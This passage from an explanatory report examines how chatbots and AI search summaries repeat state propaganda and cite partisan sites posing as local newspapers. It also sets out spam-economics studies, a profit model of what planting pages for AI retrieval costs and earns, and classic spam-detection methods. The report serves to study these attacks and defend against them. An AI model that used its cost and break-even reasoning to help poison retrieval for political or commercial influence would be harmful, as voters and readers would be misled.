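The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference in results. NewsGuard asked why Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and told the chatbot to answer yes or no, explain its answer and list its sources (*Full list of prompts and an example of a request*, 2025). A chatbot can answer a "why" question by supplying a reason without checking whether the event happened, but to answer yes or no it has to judge whether the claim is true. None of the 32 answers to the neutral version cited a Pravda site.

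Malign prompts, which made up a third of NewsGuard's prompts, widen the gap further. A chatbot that obeyed every malign prompt and answered every other question perfectly would have scored 33%. In the actual audit, four chatbots also repeated a false story in reply to a neutral question about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, so the failures weren't confined to malign prompts. But NewsGuard gave no separate totals for the three kinds of prompt in the Pravda audit, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often an ordinary user would have been misled.

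Both studies' results depend on the claims they tested. NewsGuard used only false stories already in circulation, so its audit tested hard cases. Alyukov and colleagues mixed obscure claims with three that the press had thoroughly debunked, which lowered their average. Neither 33% nor 5% is an estimate of how often ordinary news questions get a false answer.

The scoring method matters less. Alyukov and colleagues accused NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation counts as a debunk, but one that repeats the claim and only urges caution counts as a failure. The 2024 audit reports these cautionary answers separately, and not counting them as failures would have lowered the rate from 31.75% to 26.7%.

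In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its deliberate use of leading and malign prompts, arguing that some people ask chatbots to confirm what they already believe and that propagandists use chatbots to write more propaganda. It also says that its audits test claims in the month they are spreading, and that later tests of the same claims will often give different results because fact-checks have appeared by then and companies have updated their systems.

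The defence of leading prompts is convincing, because a person who has just read a false headline may well ask why the event happened. The point about timing fits the monthly audits better than the Pravda audit, because some claims in the latter could have been nearly three years old. Timing may still explain part of the gap, because NewsGuard had already called the five shared claims false in its report, and chatbots could have found that report by the time the academics ran their test.

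### The NPR test of chatbots and search engines

None of these studies showed whether people would have done better with an ordinary search. NPR, the American public radio network, tested this with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026 and published the results on 30 August. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, and used no malign prompts.

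NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered the same questions in Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the first page of links and any AI summary. It left Yandex out of the analysis of summaries because Yandex rarely produced them.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". For the comparison with ordinary search, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it never challenged the story. A page of links failed if every relevant result repeated the story uncritically.

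On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the pages of links. The AI search summaries debunked the stories in most cases, but less often than the chatbots, and they failed more often than the links. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced summaries for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

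The test was lenient on ordinary search, since a page of links passed if one relevant result didn't repeat the false story, even though a reader might have clicked on another. The chatbots still did better, which makes their advantage more convincing. The same leniency is a reason for some caution in judging the summaries, because readers also see the links below them and may find a correction there.

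One of the stories blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse on a story about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, but the real source was a video impersonating the magazine. The answer didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph.

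Google objected to the method, telling NPR that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The first objection has some merit for muddled answers, but much less for NPR's comparison with search links, which counted only responses that left the false story entirely unchallenged. Google is right that most people never ask such questions, so the results can't show how much propaganda the average user sees. But they do apply to someone who has heard a false story and wants to check it, and Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions. DuckDuckGo made a similar objection. After NPR shared the failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

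The chatbots' results roughly match the 24% that Lin and Blachez reported for English the same month, though NewsGuard was involved in both tests. NPR reported that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who studies digital political persuasion, had found a similar range of failures in an audit of some of the same chatbots on similar claims. The NPR test used only English questions, so it did not measure how the same chatbots would do in Mandarin or Russian.

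NPR also found that chatbots and AI summaries cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as those sites appeared among ordinary search links. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled the model, but the stories with the most state-aligned coverage may also have had the fewest reliable reports.

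According to NPR, Wack's working paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

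## Do chatbots cite partisan sites that pose as local newspapers?

Wack's finding about sparse reliable sources applies well to American local politics, where newspapers have been closing and partisan groups publish a great deal, some of them through websites that look like independent local newspapers. About half of chatbots' answers about elections cited such a site in two tests in autumn 2026, one covering seven chatbots and the other mainly ChatGPT.

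### What the sites are and who runs them

Researchers often call these sites "pink slime", after a filler in ground beef. A typical one has a name like the *Ann Arbor Times* and promises community news, but doesn't make clear who pays for it. Columbia Journalism Review describes networks of them that run computer-generated stories, often without bylines. It distinguishes them from partisan newsrooms, which usually have real connections to their area and sometimes do original reporting. Any count of the sites depends partly on how the person counting separates the two.

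Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reported that NewsGuard had counted at least 1,265 partisan sites posing as local newspapers in June 2024, compared with 1,213 daily newspapers in the United States. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out weekly papers and one group can run hundreds of sites. But Audacy's *Fake news outlets now outnumber real news outlets online* reported that newspapers were disappearing at a rate of two and a half a week, and 45% of the sites were aimed at places in swing states.

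Newspaper closures create data voids in local politics. A search about a city council candidate may return the candidate's own website and little else, so a new site with a few articles about that candidate has a good chance of being included in the chatbot's prompt.

Allies of both US parties run partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. Metric Media had nearly 1,300, and Columbia Journalism Review traced payments to the network back to organisations with ties to conservative megadonors. Before the 2022 midterms, Democratic operatives set up at least 51, according to Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022). Campaigns then quoted the sites in their advertisements, which made party attacks look like a newspaper's findings. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue linked at least seven sites to the conservative Lincoln Media Foundation. In Virginia,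 Democrats owned a "local independent" outlet that supported redistricting, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Local independent’ pro-redistricting outlet in Virginia is owned by Democrats*.

### Slant that fact-checking misses

Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* describes at least six sites run by One Nation, a group that works with the Senate Republicans' main election fund and doesn't have to name its donors. One of them, the Alaska Navigator, calls itself independent. In June 2026 it reported that Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator running for re-election, was leading efforts to combat fentanyl trafficking. Its only evidence was Sullivan's vote for a 2025 law that 84 senators supported. He was not the law's sponsor or one of its 16 original co-sponsors.

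A fact-checker would struggle with this article because Sullivan did vote for the law and "leading efforts" is too vague to disprove. Another One Nation site, Iowa Voice, praised a Republican candidate's bill to abolish the estate tax as a help to family farms, without mentioning that the tax affects only 0.3% of farms. NewsGuard's audits of provably false claims wouldn't cover articles like these. A summary that repeated them accurately would also pass Xu and colleagues' check against the cited pages.

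The sites sometimes publish falsehoods. Popular Information says One Nation's Georgia site, the Peach State Post, falsely suggested that the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff opposed increasing the Child Tax Credit. But the site also copied a whole story from an Atlanta news outlet, so someone who judged it by a few articles might find nothing wrong.

Readers find the sites hard to recognise too. Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, showed people real local news sites and Metric Media sites, according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* Even those who received a tip sheet on what to look for didn't strongly prefer the real sites, so clicking on a chatbot's citation may not help a reader much.

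The Alaska Navigator names its owner only in small, faint type at the bottom of its pages. Some text-extraction software deletes footers, so a summariser that relies on it may never receive the owner's name.

### NewsGuard's audit of seven chatbots

On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* magazine that measured how often chatbots cite these sites. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the percentages in the table below. They correspond to 24 answers from each chatbot.

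| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

Only one of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site described the site as partisan. In 13 answers, such a site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed.

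Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These figures add up to exactly 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks published much more often during the period. That could explain the gap even if the chatbots have no political preference, because a network with more articles has more chances to match a question.

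NewsGuard built its prompts around the twelve sites, so the prompts probably favoured subjects those sites had covered. The 48.2% is therefore not an estimate for election questions in general. The differences between chatbots are also uncertain. ChatGPT gave 24 answers, so its true rate on such prompts could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. Liu and colleagues' experiment also showed that a chatbot can cite a page without repeating its claims.

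The result also helps to advertise a browser extension that NewsGuard sells, which shows NewsGuard's ratings beside the sources in ChatGPT and Gemini answers. *Politico* published the audit but didn't repeat it.

The wording of a citation rarely helps readers tell these sites from real local newspapers. In Alaska, the Navigator competes to cover the same Senate race as the Alaska Independent, which belongs to the left-leaning American Independent network. The Juneau Independent, a real local news outlet, had to explain that it was unconnected to the Alaska Independent.

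### The 37 sites that NPR investigated

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes an NPR investigation of 37 websites that VisionHeight, a digital security firm, had linked to one another. NPR published the investigation on 30 October, four days before the midterm elections. Ten of the sites posed as local news outlets, and each promoted a different Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. Each of these candidates also had a second site, with opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The other sites promoted candidates for federal, state and local offices, most of them Democrats.

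The sites probably have a single operator. All of them were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. NPR couldn't find out who runs them. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's organisation for House races, denied involvement, as did one of the candidates.

One of the ten, the Kalamazoo Beacon, claimed to report on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. All 16 of its stories were about Sean McCann, the Democratic candidate in Michigan's 4th district. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates there cared about affordability, it listed McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Beacon.

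That statement may have been true, because a site that writes about only one candidate will contain more detail about that candidate's plans than about anyone else's. ChatGPT presented the amount of published detail as a point in McCann's favour, so an operator could improve a candidate's position in such an answer by publishing more, without making false claims.

NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers (51%). It cited a site posing as a local news outlet in 17 of those answers and one of the network's state-level sites in the other two. The result was clearest in the smallest races. In answers about five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited a site called the Wolverine State Report every time.

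The sites were only five weeks old when chatbots cited them, which is notably fast given that Liu and colleagues got no citations for the posts on their own blog. But their trial lasted only a week, and the operator of the 37 sites had more time and many more web addresses.

NPR initially asked each question only once, and a chatbot may cite different sources if asked again. NPR later repeated one question five times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon in all five answers but credited McCann with the most detailed plan in only some of them.

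Most of the 37 sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records, so the network is less deceptive than it first sounds. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it made sense for campaigns to write for chatbots. She objected to posing as a news outlet, which she considered deceptive, and to not disclosing who was paying.

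OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements", and that the company acts on problems that others report. The first point is weak here because readers can't allow for a source's interests without knowing who runs it, and NPR's reporters had failed to find out who ran the Beacon. The second is hard to assess because it was unclear what OpenAI had changed, and ChatGPT was still citing the Beacon after the company replied.

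OpenAI bans political advertisements in ChatGPT and forbids people to use its products for mass campaign messaging (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Neither rule stops ChatGPT from finding a campaign-style site through search and citing it. VisionHeight suspected the operator used AI to write some of the articles because they appeared in large batches, but Bot Mutiny's account doesn't identify a tool.

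### Why Google's products mostly avoided the network

Gemini cited none of the 37 sites in NPR's test, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites didn't appear on the first page of Google's search results or in its AI Overviews either. These results aren't independent, because Google's AI features rely on its search ranking.

One explanation is that Google gives more weight to reputation. A five-week-old site has few links from established sites, so it would rank near the bottom if links counted heavily. If relevance to the question counted more, the site would rank near the top, because an article about McCann's affordability plan almost perfectly matches a question about affordability in McCann's district. ChatGPT's citations look more like the result of ranking by relevance, but outsiders can't inspect how Google or ChatGPT ranks pages.

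Google may also have acted against the network before NPR ran its test. In early October, VisionHeight found at least one of the sites on Google's first page, above Ballotpedia, a well-known reference site on American elections. Google told NPR that it had detected a breach of its policies and taken "swift action". If it acted before 22 October, NPR tested Google's results after that action, and users may have seen the sites in the weeks before.

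The operator had tried to make the sites easy for AI systems to use. The sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, formatted many articles as questions and answers, and listed their articles in an llms.txt file. NPR's test can't show whether any of this helped, because it didn't compare the sites with similar ones that lacked these features.

Google's advantage was smaller in NewsGuard's audit, where Gemini cited a partisan site in 10 of 24 answers. That audit covered different sites, some from publishers that had been active for years. Google's systems may be good at excluding batches of new sites that break its spam rules but less effective against partisan publishers that follow them.

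### How many voters see these answers

Neither investigation measured how often real voters ask questions like these. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) says about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, but only a small proportion of voters knowingly use them for information about politics and elections. Novaknown reports that 13% of US adults in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey said they used chatbots to get news.

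NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political prompts a week, mainly to ChatGPT and Google's AI. Evertune, an AI marketing company, made the estimate in a study commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. Both companies have a reason to want campaigns to take chatbots seriously, but the number is still small. If all the prompts came from the United States, they would amount to about one a week for every 400 adults, and many would concern national politics, where partisan local sites face far more competition.

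Other studies suggest that these sites are not the main source for ordinary questions about candidates. States United, an American non-profit, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from autumn 2025 and winter 2026 about elections in six states, and found that Wikipedia was the dominant source for questions about candidates. Evertune found that chatbots mostly cited news coverage, but also repeatedly cited Ossoff's campaign website because its issue pages were detailed and clearly labelled.

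Campaigns can therefore get their message into chatbots' answers without disguising it. When a chatbot cites Ossoff's website, readers can at least see that the information comes from Ossoff, but they get no such warning when it cites the Kalamazoo Beacon, and McCann's plan appears to have a newspaper's backing.

Nobody seems to have tested whether that difference changes votes. NewsGuard and NPR recorded what chatbots cited but didn't measure what readers believed afterwards. An experiment could give randomly chosen voters the same answer with different sources, some disguised and some labelled as partisan, and compare their opinions of the candidates. It would be most useful for races such as city council elections, where voters often know little about the candidates and ChatGPT cited the network every time.

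## What does an attack cost, and what does it earn?

A domain name costs about $10, so whoever set up the 37 sites promoting candidates could have registered them for around $370. Whether such a scheme is worth running depends on how many people it reaches and what the operator gains from each. Nobody seems to have measured either for AI answers, but researchers have for email and search spam, where operators also put out a great deal that almost everyone ignores.

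### What email spam earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured spam sales from inside Storm, a botnet, which is a group of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's machines received their instructions through other infected machines that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the instructions that passed through. Anyone who clicked on a changed link reached a harmless copy of the spammers' site, which logged each attempt to pay and then showed an error page.

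Over 26 days, the orders covered 347.6 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. About 82.7 million reached a mail server, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Their purchases would have totalled $2,731.88. The relays handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the researchers estimated that the whole campaign took in about $7,000 a day and would take in $3.5 million over a year of continuous sending.

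Profit was harder to estimate. The pharmacy and the spammer probably split the income, and the going rate for sending spam was a little under $80 per million emails. At that price, sending the 347.6 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times what the customers would have paid. Kanich and colleagues calculated that hired delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be profitable. They suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, in which case the main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers.

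A second campaign offered a free program for viewing an electronic postcard. In the criminals' version, the program installed Storm. About one email in 265,000 led someone to run it, roughly 47 times the success rate of the campaign that required a payment.

Kanich and colleagues strongly warned other researchers against using their rates in any other setting, and nothing suggests that one in 12.4 million is the right rate for a false news article. Their accounting method is still useful because it shows that a tiny response rate can be profitable if reaching each extra person costs almost nothing.

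### The part that spammers couldn't easily replace

Three years later, many of the same researchers studied the rest of the spam business in *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They traced who registered the domains, who hosted the sites and which stores were behind them, and made more than 100 test purchases to find out which banks handled the payments.

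Most of what a spammer needed was cheap and easy to replace. Domains cost under $1 each in bulk, and hosting from companies that ignored complaints started at about $30 a month. Criminals could rent a thousand infected computers in Asia for $5 to $10. But just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A store that lost its bank needed days or weeks to find another, and the researchers found no one who would provide even an indirect account in less than five days.

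The three kinds of attacker in news differ a lot in how easily other companies can cut off their income. A content farm funded by advertising needs an advertising network to pay it and usually needs Google to send it readers, so one or two companies can cut off its income. The Eastmere ferry company sells tickets through its ordinary bank account, which a bank is unlikely to close over a misleading article. A political group gets its money from donors and doesn't need readers to pay.

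### Advertising beside trending news

The closest precedent for news is a study of sites that chased popular searches. In *Fashion Crimes*, Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011) took fast-rising searches from Google's hourly list and ran them on Google and Yahoo every four hours for nine months, starting in July 2010. They found 629 sites that existed mainly to show adverts, typically with a few copied or lightly altered sentences about the day's news. At least one of these sites appeared in the results for 77% of the 19,792 trending searches.

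The researchers combined each site's position in the results with the popularity of the search and estimated that the sites received 4.28 million visits a month. They then worked out what an average visit was worth:

| Type of advert | Share of visits to sites that had it | Visitors who bring in money | Payment for each | Average income per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by the click | 94% | 2% | 97 cents | 1.82 cents |
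| Banner, paid by the view | 53% | All | 0.53 cents | 0.28 cents |
| Commission on sales | 33% | 2% | 26.5 cents | 0.17 cents |
| Total | | | | 2.28 cents |

The researchers assumed that 2% of visitors click on an advert. A commission is paid only if the visitor then buys something, so the 26.5 cents is an average over all clicks. At about 2.3 cents a visit, the sites together made $97,637 a month.

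That was an upper limit. Google kept about 32% of advertising income, and deducting this from the pay-per-click income lowers the value of a visit to about 1.7 cents. There were also hosting costs. Most sites in the largest group of linked sites used one hosting company, which charged $140 a month per server. The average site in the study earned only $155 a month from trending searches before Google's share, and a few sites received most of the visits, so a typical site may not have covered its hosting from this traffic alone. Moore and colleagues noted that the servers probably had other uses.

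The advert-filled sites were more common where there was less to gain. At least one appeared in the top ten results for 60% of trending search terms that peaked at fewer than 1,000 searches a day, compared with 17.4% of those that peaked at more than 100,000. The sites were also less common where advertisers paid more per click, which Moore and colleagues thought might be due to stronger competition from legitimate sites. The same explanation would fit the recent experiments with AI search, in which planted articles did better on subjects that nobody else had covered.

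### What a fake news site costs now

WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), an investigation by The Florida Trib, gives the best recent account of production costs. The South Florida Standard published about three stories a day under the names of invented reporters with AI-generated portraits. Many were reworded articles from a real site, Florida Politics. The investigators traced the Standard to Drew Chapin, who runs a company that helps clients push unwanted results down in web searches.

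Chapin showed a reporter how an AI assistant could turn a $10 domain name and a short prompt into a local news site in 15 minutes, with a mission statement, staff biographies and articles. By his own count, he had set up 17 such sites, with more than 3,500 pages and over 44,000 visitors in total, or about 13 visitors a page. At the 1.7 cents per visitor from the 2011 study, the 17 sites would have earned about $750 in total from advertising. Chapin called the project an experiment and said it hadn't worked very well, because search engines could tell his sites from the *New York Times*.

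The site's administrators told The Florida Trib that they planned to build up the Standard's standing with search engines and sell it to an investor in domain names, not to earn advertising income. Kevin DeLuca, the Yale political scientist, suggested that the owner of such a site could also take money to place articles for a campaign that needs good publicity or a company that wants to influence opinion.

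Getting people to look at a site can cost far more than building it. Popular Information found that One Nation had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 on Facebook and Instagram adverts for its six sites by early August 2026, most of it since June. That is at least $33,000 a site, more than 3,000 times the price of a $10 domain. The total was still less than half a percent of the $70 million or more that One Nation had given to the Senate Republicans' election fund. The group also made one site look established for free. It registered the Alaska Navigator's domain in March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January, which someone had added with a tool for generating dummy content.

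A site without promotion may reach almost nobody. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* describes The Wire by Acutus, whose operator could fill in a form and have AI write an article. The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, connected the site to a public relations agency. The site published 94 articles over several months, almost all favourable to causes or companies that the agency represented, and received hardly any visits or attention on social media. That would be a failure for a site run for advertising revenue. For a client who only wanted chatbots to find the articles, visits would be a poor measure of success, and nobody seems to have checked whether chatbots cited them.

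### How many AI-written sites there are, and who pays for them

NewsGuard (2026) had listed 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and said the list was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. To be listed, a site must have a substantial amount of AI-written text, fail to disclose this clearly, and look to an average reader like the work of human journalists. Software from Pangram Labs picks out candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts check them. According to Plagiarism Today, a later update raised the count to more than 3,700, up from 277 in June 2023.

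Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist, has found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, far more than NewsGuard has counted, according to Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. Both counts depend on where people look and what they accept as proof, so the difference is weak evidence of how common such sites are in France compared with elsewhere. It does suggest that NewsGuard's list is incomplete. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers and so may have a reason to overcount, but on this evidence its count is more likely to be too low than too high.

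Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, or dozens of sites each. That makes sense if text is cheap to produce and readers are hard to attract. An operator who has found a way to attract traffic can repeat it on another domain for a few dollars and link the sites to one another, as the largest group in the 2011 study did.

Much of the money comes from ordinary companies that don't know where their adverts appear, because automated systems place them. NewsGuard had earlier counted 141 well-known brands advertising on such sites within two months. In one case, a content farm called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola sponsored the Super Bowl and had threatened to stop. Adverts for Expedia, AT&T and YouTube appeared with the story.

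The readers often come from Google. Jordaan reports that the French sites rewrite real journalism to get into AI search and Google Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles on phones. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a similar English-language business. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling publications, including *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*, and filled them with AI-generated articles under the names of invented experts. Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, and the company's articles often appeared at the very top of the "For You" section of Google News. The company stopped publishing in September 2026, after the reporters exposed it.

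Reliable figures for what such sites earn today are hard to find. The 2011 estimate of 2.3 cents a visit is still one of the few that include their calculations, although advertising prices have changed since then.

### A simple profit model

The gain from any of these schemes depends on the number of pages (N), the chance that a page is used (p), the value of a used page to its owner (v) and the total cost (C):

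Profit = N × p × v − C

The table applies the formula to an advertising farm, the ferry company, and a group promoting one candidate for the House of Representatives. The farm's page counts as used when Google shows it prominently and people click. For the other two attackers, a page counts as used when an AI system both retrieves it and repeats its claim, the two conditions described earlier.

| | Advertising farm | Ferry company | House campaign |
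|---|---|---|---|
| Pages (N) | 10,000 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) | 16 |
| Chance that a page is used (p) | 2% (assumed) | 25% (assumed) | 25% (assumed) |
| Reach of a used page | 5,000 visits (assumed) | 300 answers (assumed) | 300 answers (assumed) |
| Value of each visit or answer | 1.7 cents | $1.20 (assumed) | 50 cents |
| Value of a used page (v) | $85 | $360 | $150 |
| Total value (N × p × v) | $17,000 | $1,800 | $600 |
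| Cost (C, mostly assumed) | $4,800 | $500 | $300 |
| Profit | $12,200 | $1,300 | $300 |

Three of the inputs come from sources. The 1.7 cents is the 2011 value of a visit after Google's share. The 16 pages are the 16 stories that Bot Mutiny reports for the Kalamazoo Beacon. The 50 cents is the value to a campaign of showing its message to one voter, and is within the 25 cents to $1 that Kanich and colleagues gave for reaching one person by post. The $1.20 assumes that one reader in 50 buys a ferry pass that brings the company $60 in profit.

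The cost estimates use prices of 5 cents per generated article, $10 per domain, $20 a month to host a site and $25 an hour for work. The farm has ten sites and one full-time worker for a month. The ferry company posts on other people's platforms, so it pays for 20 hours of work and almost nothing else. The campaign pays for ten hours of work and one site for two months.

The profits depend heavily on the assumptions, so the break-even points are more informative. The farm breaks even if about one page in 180 is used. The ferry company and the campaign each need two pages to be used. If the farm's pages drew only about 13 visitors each, as Chapin's did, it would take in roughly $2,100 and lose $2,700. The text would cost the same, so the difference would come entirely from whether Google sent readers.

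The value of a used page also depends on what the attacker sells. If the ferry company were a lender that made $600 from each new customer, the same 20 articles would bring in $18,000. Sellers of expensive products therefore have much more reason to manipulate AI answers than most local businesses do. The campaign's total is small because each answer is counted only as publicity, worth 50 cents. In a council election that a few dozen votes might decide, an answer that changed someone's mind could be worth far more, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

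### What changes when readers don't click

AI summaries reduce the farm's income because a reader who gets the answer from the summary may not open the page, and the adverts then earn nothing from that reader. If summaries cut the farm's visits by half, its profit would fall from $12,200 to $3,700. The farm would lose money if its visits fell by more than about 72%. The number of visits that content farms lose to AI answers is unknown.

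This may be one reason farms try so hard to appear in Discover and Google News. Those feeds have traditionally shown headlines that people have to click, so they can still bring visits when AI answers replace ordinary search results. A farm that can't get into them has less reason to publish than it did a few years ago.

The ferry company and the campaign lose nothing when readers don't click, because their message is in the answer itself, where it may be more persuasive than on an unfamiliar website. Readers also have to do very little. In the Storm study, an offer that required only a free download did far better than one that required a payment, and someone who reads that McCann has the most detailed plan doesn't even need to download anything. The shift from links to answers therefore makes publishing for advertising money less attractive and publishing for influence or sales more so.

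Influence is harder to measure than advertising income. A content farm can see every day which pages make money and stop producing the others. A campaign can ask a chatbot questions and see whether its site appears, but it can't see how many voters received the same answer or what they thought of it. Some buyers may therefore pay for AI influence that doesn't work, and the sellers have little reason to tell them.

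### Does cheap text make attacks cheap?

If each article in the model cost $10, as it might if a low-paid writer produced it, rather than 5 cents, the farm would lose about $87,000 a month. The ferry company would still make $1,100 and the campaign $140. Cheap text is essential to someone who needs 10,000 pages but makes little difference to someone who needs 20.

Farms could get text cheaply even before LLMs. The sites in the 2011 study copied their sentences or used software to alter them slightly, which cost almost nothing. An LLM produces more readable text, and it can also write about a candidate or product that has no existing articles to copy.

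Getting a page indexed, trusted and retrieved is still difficult in many cases. Chapin couldn't gain visibility in search with thousands of pages, and Liu and colleagues' own blog went uncited. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that Google's products avoided promoting the 37 candidate sites. Reputation costs more than text, and Brown Brothers bought whole publications to get it. One entrepreneur in Serbia runs more than 2,000 sites, including the former address of the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily*, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. An old domain can bring links and a familiar name that a new one would take years to earn.

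ChatGPT is the main counterexample, because it often cited the 37 sites when they were only weeks old. The operator may have spent a few hundred dollars and apparently didn't need to buy an established site. A site's reputation was hard to build on Google but mattered much less on ChatGPT, at least for these questions.

Many of the questions were also about races with little other coverage. As in 2011, the easiest subjects to take over are those that few people search for, so planted text that is likely to be used tends to reach a small audience. An attack on the Eastmere bridge story or a council election can be very cheap, but influencing answers about a national story would probably require an established site or a large advertising budget, and generated text makes neither cheaper.

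## How well can spam sites and poisoned pages be detected?

Good detection makes attacks more expensive, because a spammer has to replace every site that a search engine recognises and removes. Search companies were working on detection long before AI summaries existed. *Know your neighbors* (2006) describes two main kinds of web spam besides cloaking. Content spam fills a page with words chosen to match searches, and link spam uses links to make a site look important. Each of the classic methods for catching these three kinds of spam relies on an assumption about how spammers behave, and some of those assumptions are less reliable now than others.

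### Counting words

For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues read 17,168 English pages that Microsoft's search engine had collected in August 2004 and judged 2,364 of them (13.8%) to be spam. They then looked for differences that a computer could measure quickly.

One measure was how much a page shrank when compressed. Compression software replaces repeated text with a short reference to the first copy, so a page that repeats its keywords shrinks a lot. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Two other measures were the number of very common words, which keyword lists tend to leave out, and how often each three-word sequence appeared in the rest of the collection. Words picked at random from a dictionary form sequences that rarely appear elsewhere.

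Compression, the best of these measures, found only 28% of the spam on its own. When the researchers combined all the measures in a set of decision trees, which sort pages through a series of yes-or-no tests, they found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 non-spam pages, or 1.3%.

The method assumes that spammers write for a ranking program and don't care how the text reads. That was a safe assumption in 2004, when readable text cost money to produce.

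### Passing trust along links

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) introduced in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, ignores the words on a page. A person checks a small number of sites and picks out the good ones, called seeds. Software then passes trust from the seeds to the pages they link to, and from those pages to others. The assumption is that good pages seldom link to bad ones. The formula is

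t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t is the list of trust scores, one for each page. The list d contains the starting scores, which split a total of 1 equally among the seeds and are 0 for every other page. T is a table of links, in which a page that links to n others gives each of them 1/n of its trust. The number α, usually 0.85, is the weight given to the links, and the remaining 0.15 goes to the seeds. Since t appears on both sides, the computer starts with t = d and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle, which takes about 20 rounds.

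The four-page graph that the researchers use to explain link tables can stand for Eastmere. Page 1 is the council's website, the only seed, and it links to the Courier (page 2). The Courier links to a local forum (page 3). The forum links back to the Courier and also, because the ferry company has posted there, to the company's false article (page 4). The formula then gives four equations:

t₁ = 0.15
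t₂ = 0.85 × (t₁ + t₃/2)
t₃ = 0.85 × t₂
t₄ = 0.85 × t₃/2

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives t₂ = 0.1275 + 0.36125 × t₂, so t₂ is about 0.200. The other scores follow from that. The last column of the table shows PageRank, the older score that TrustRank adapts. PageRank uses the same formula but gives every page an equal share of d.

| Page | Links to | TrustRank | PageRank |
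|---|---|---|---|
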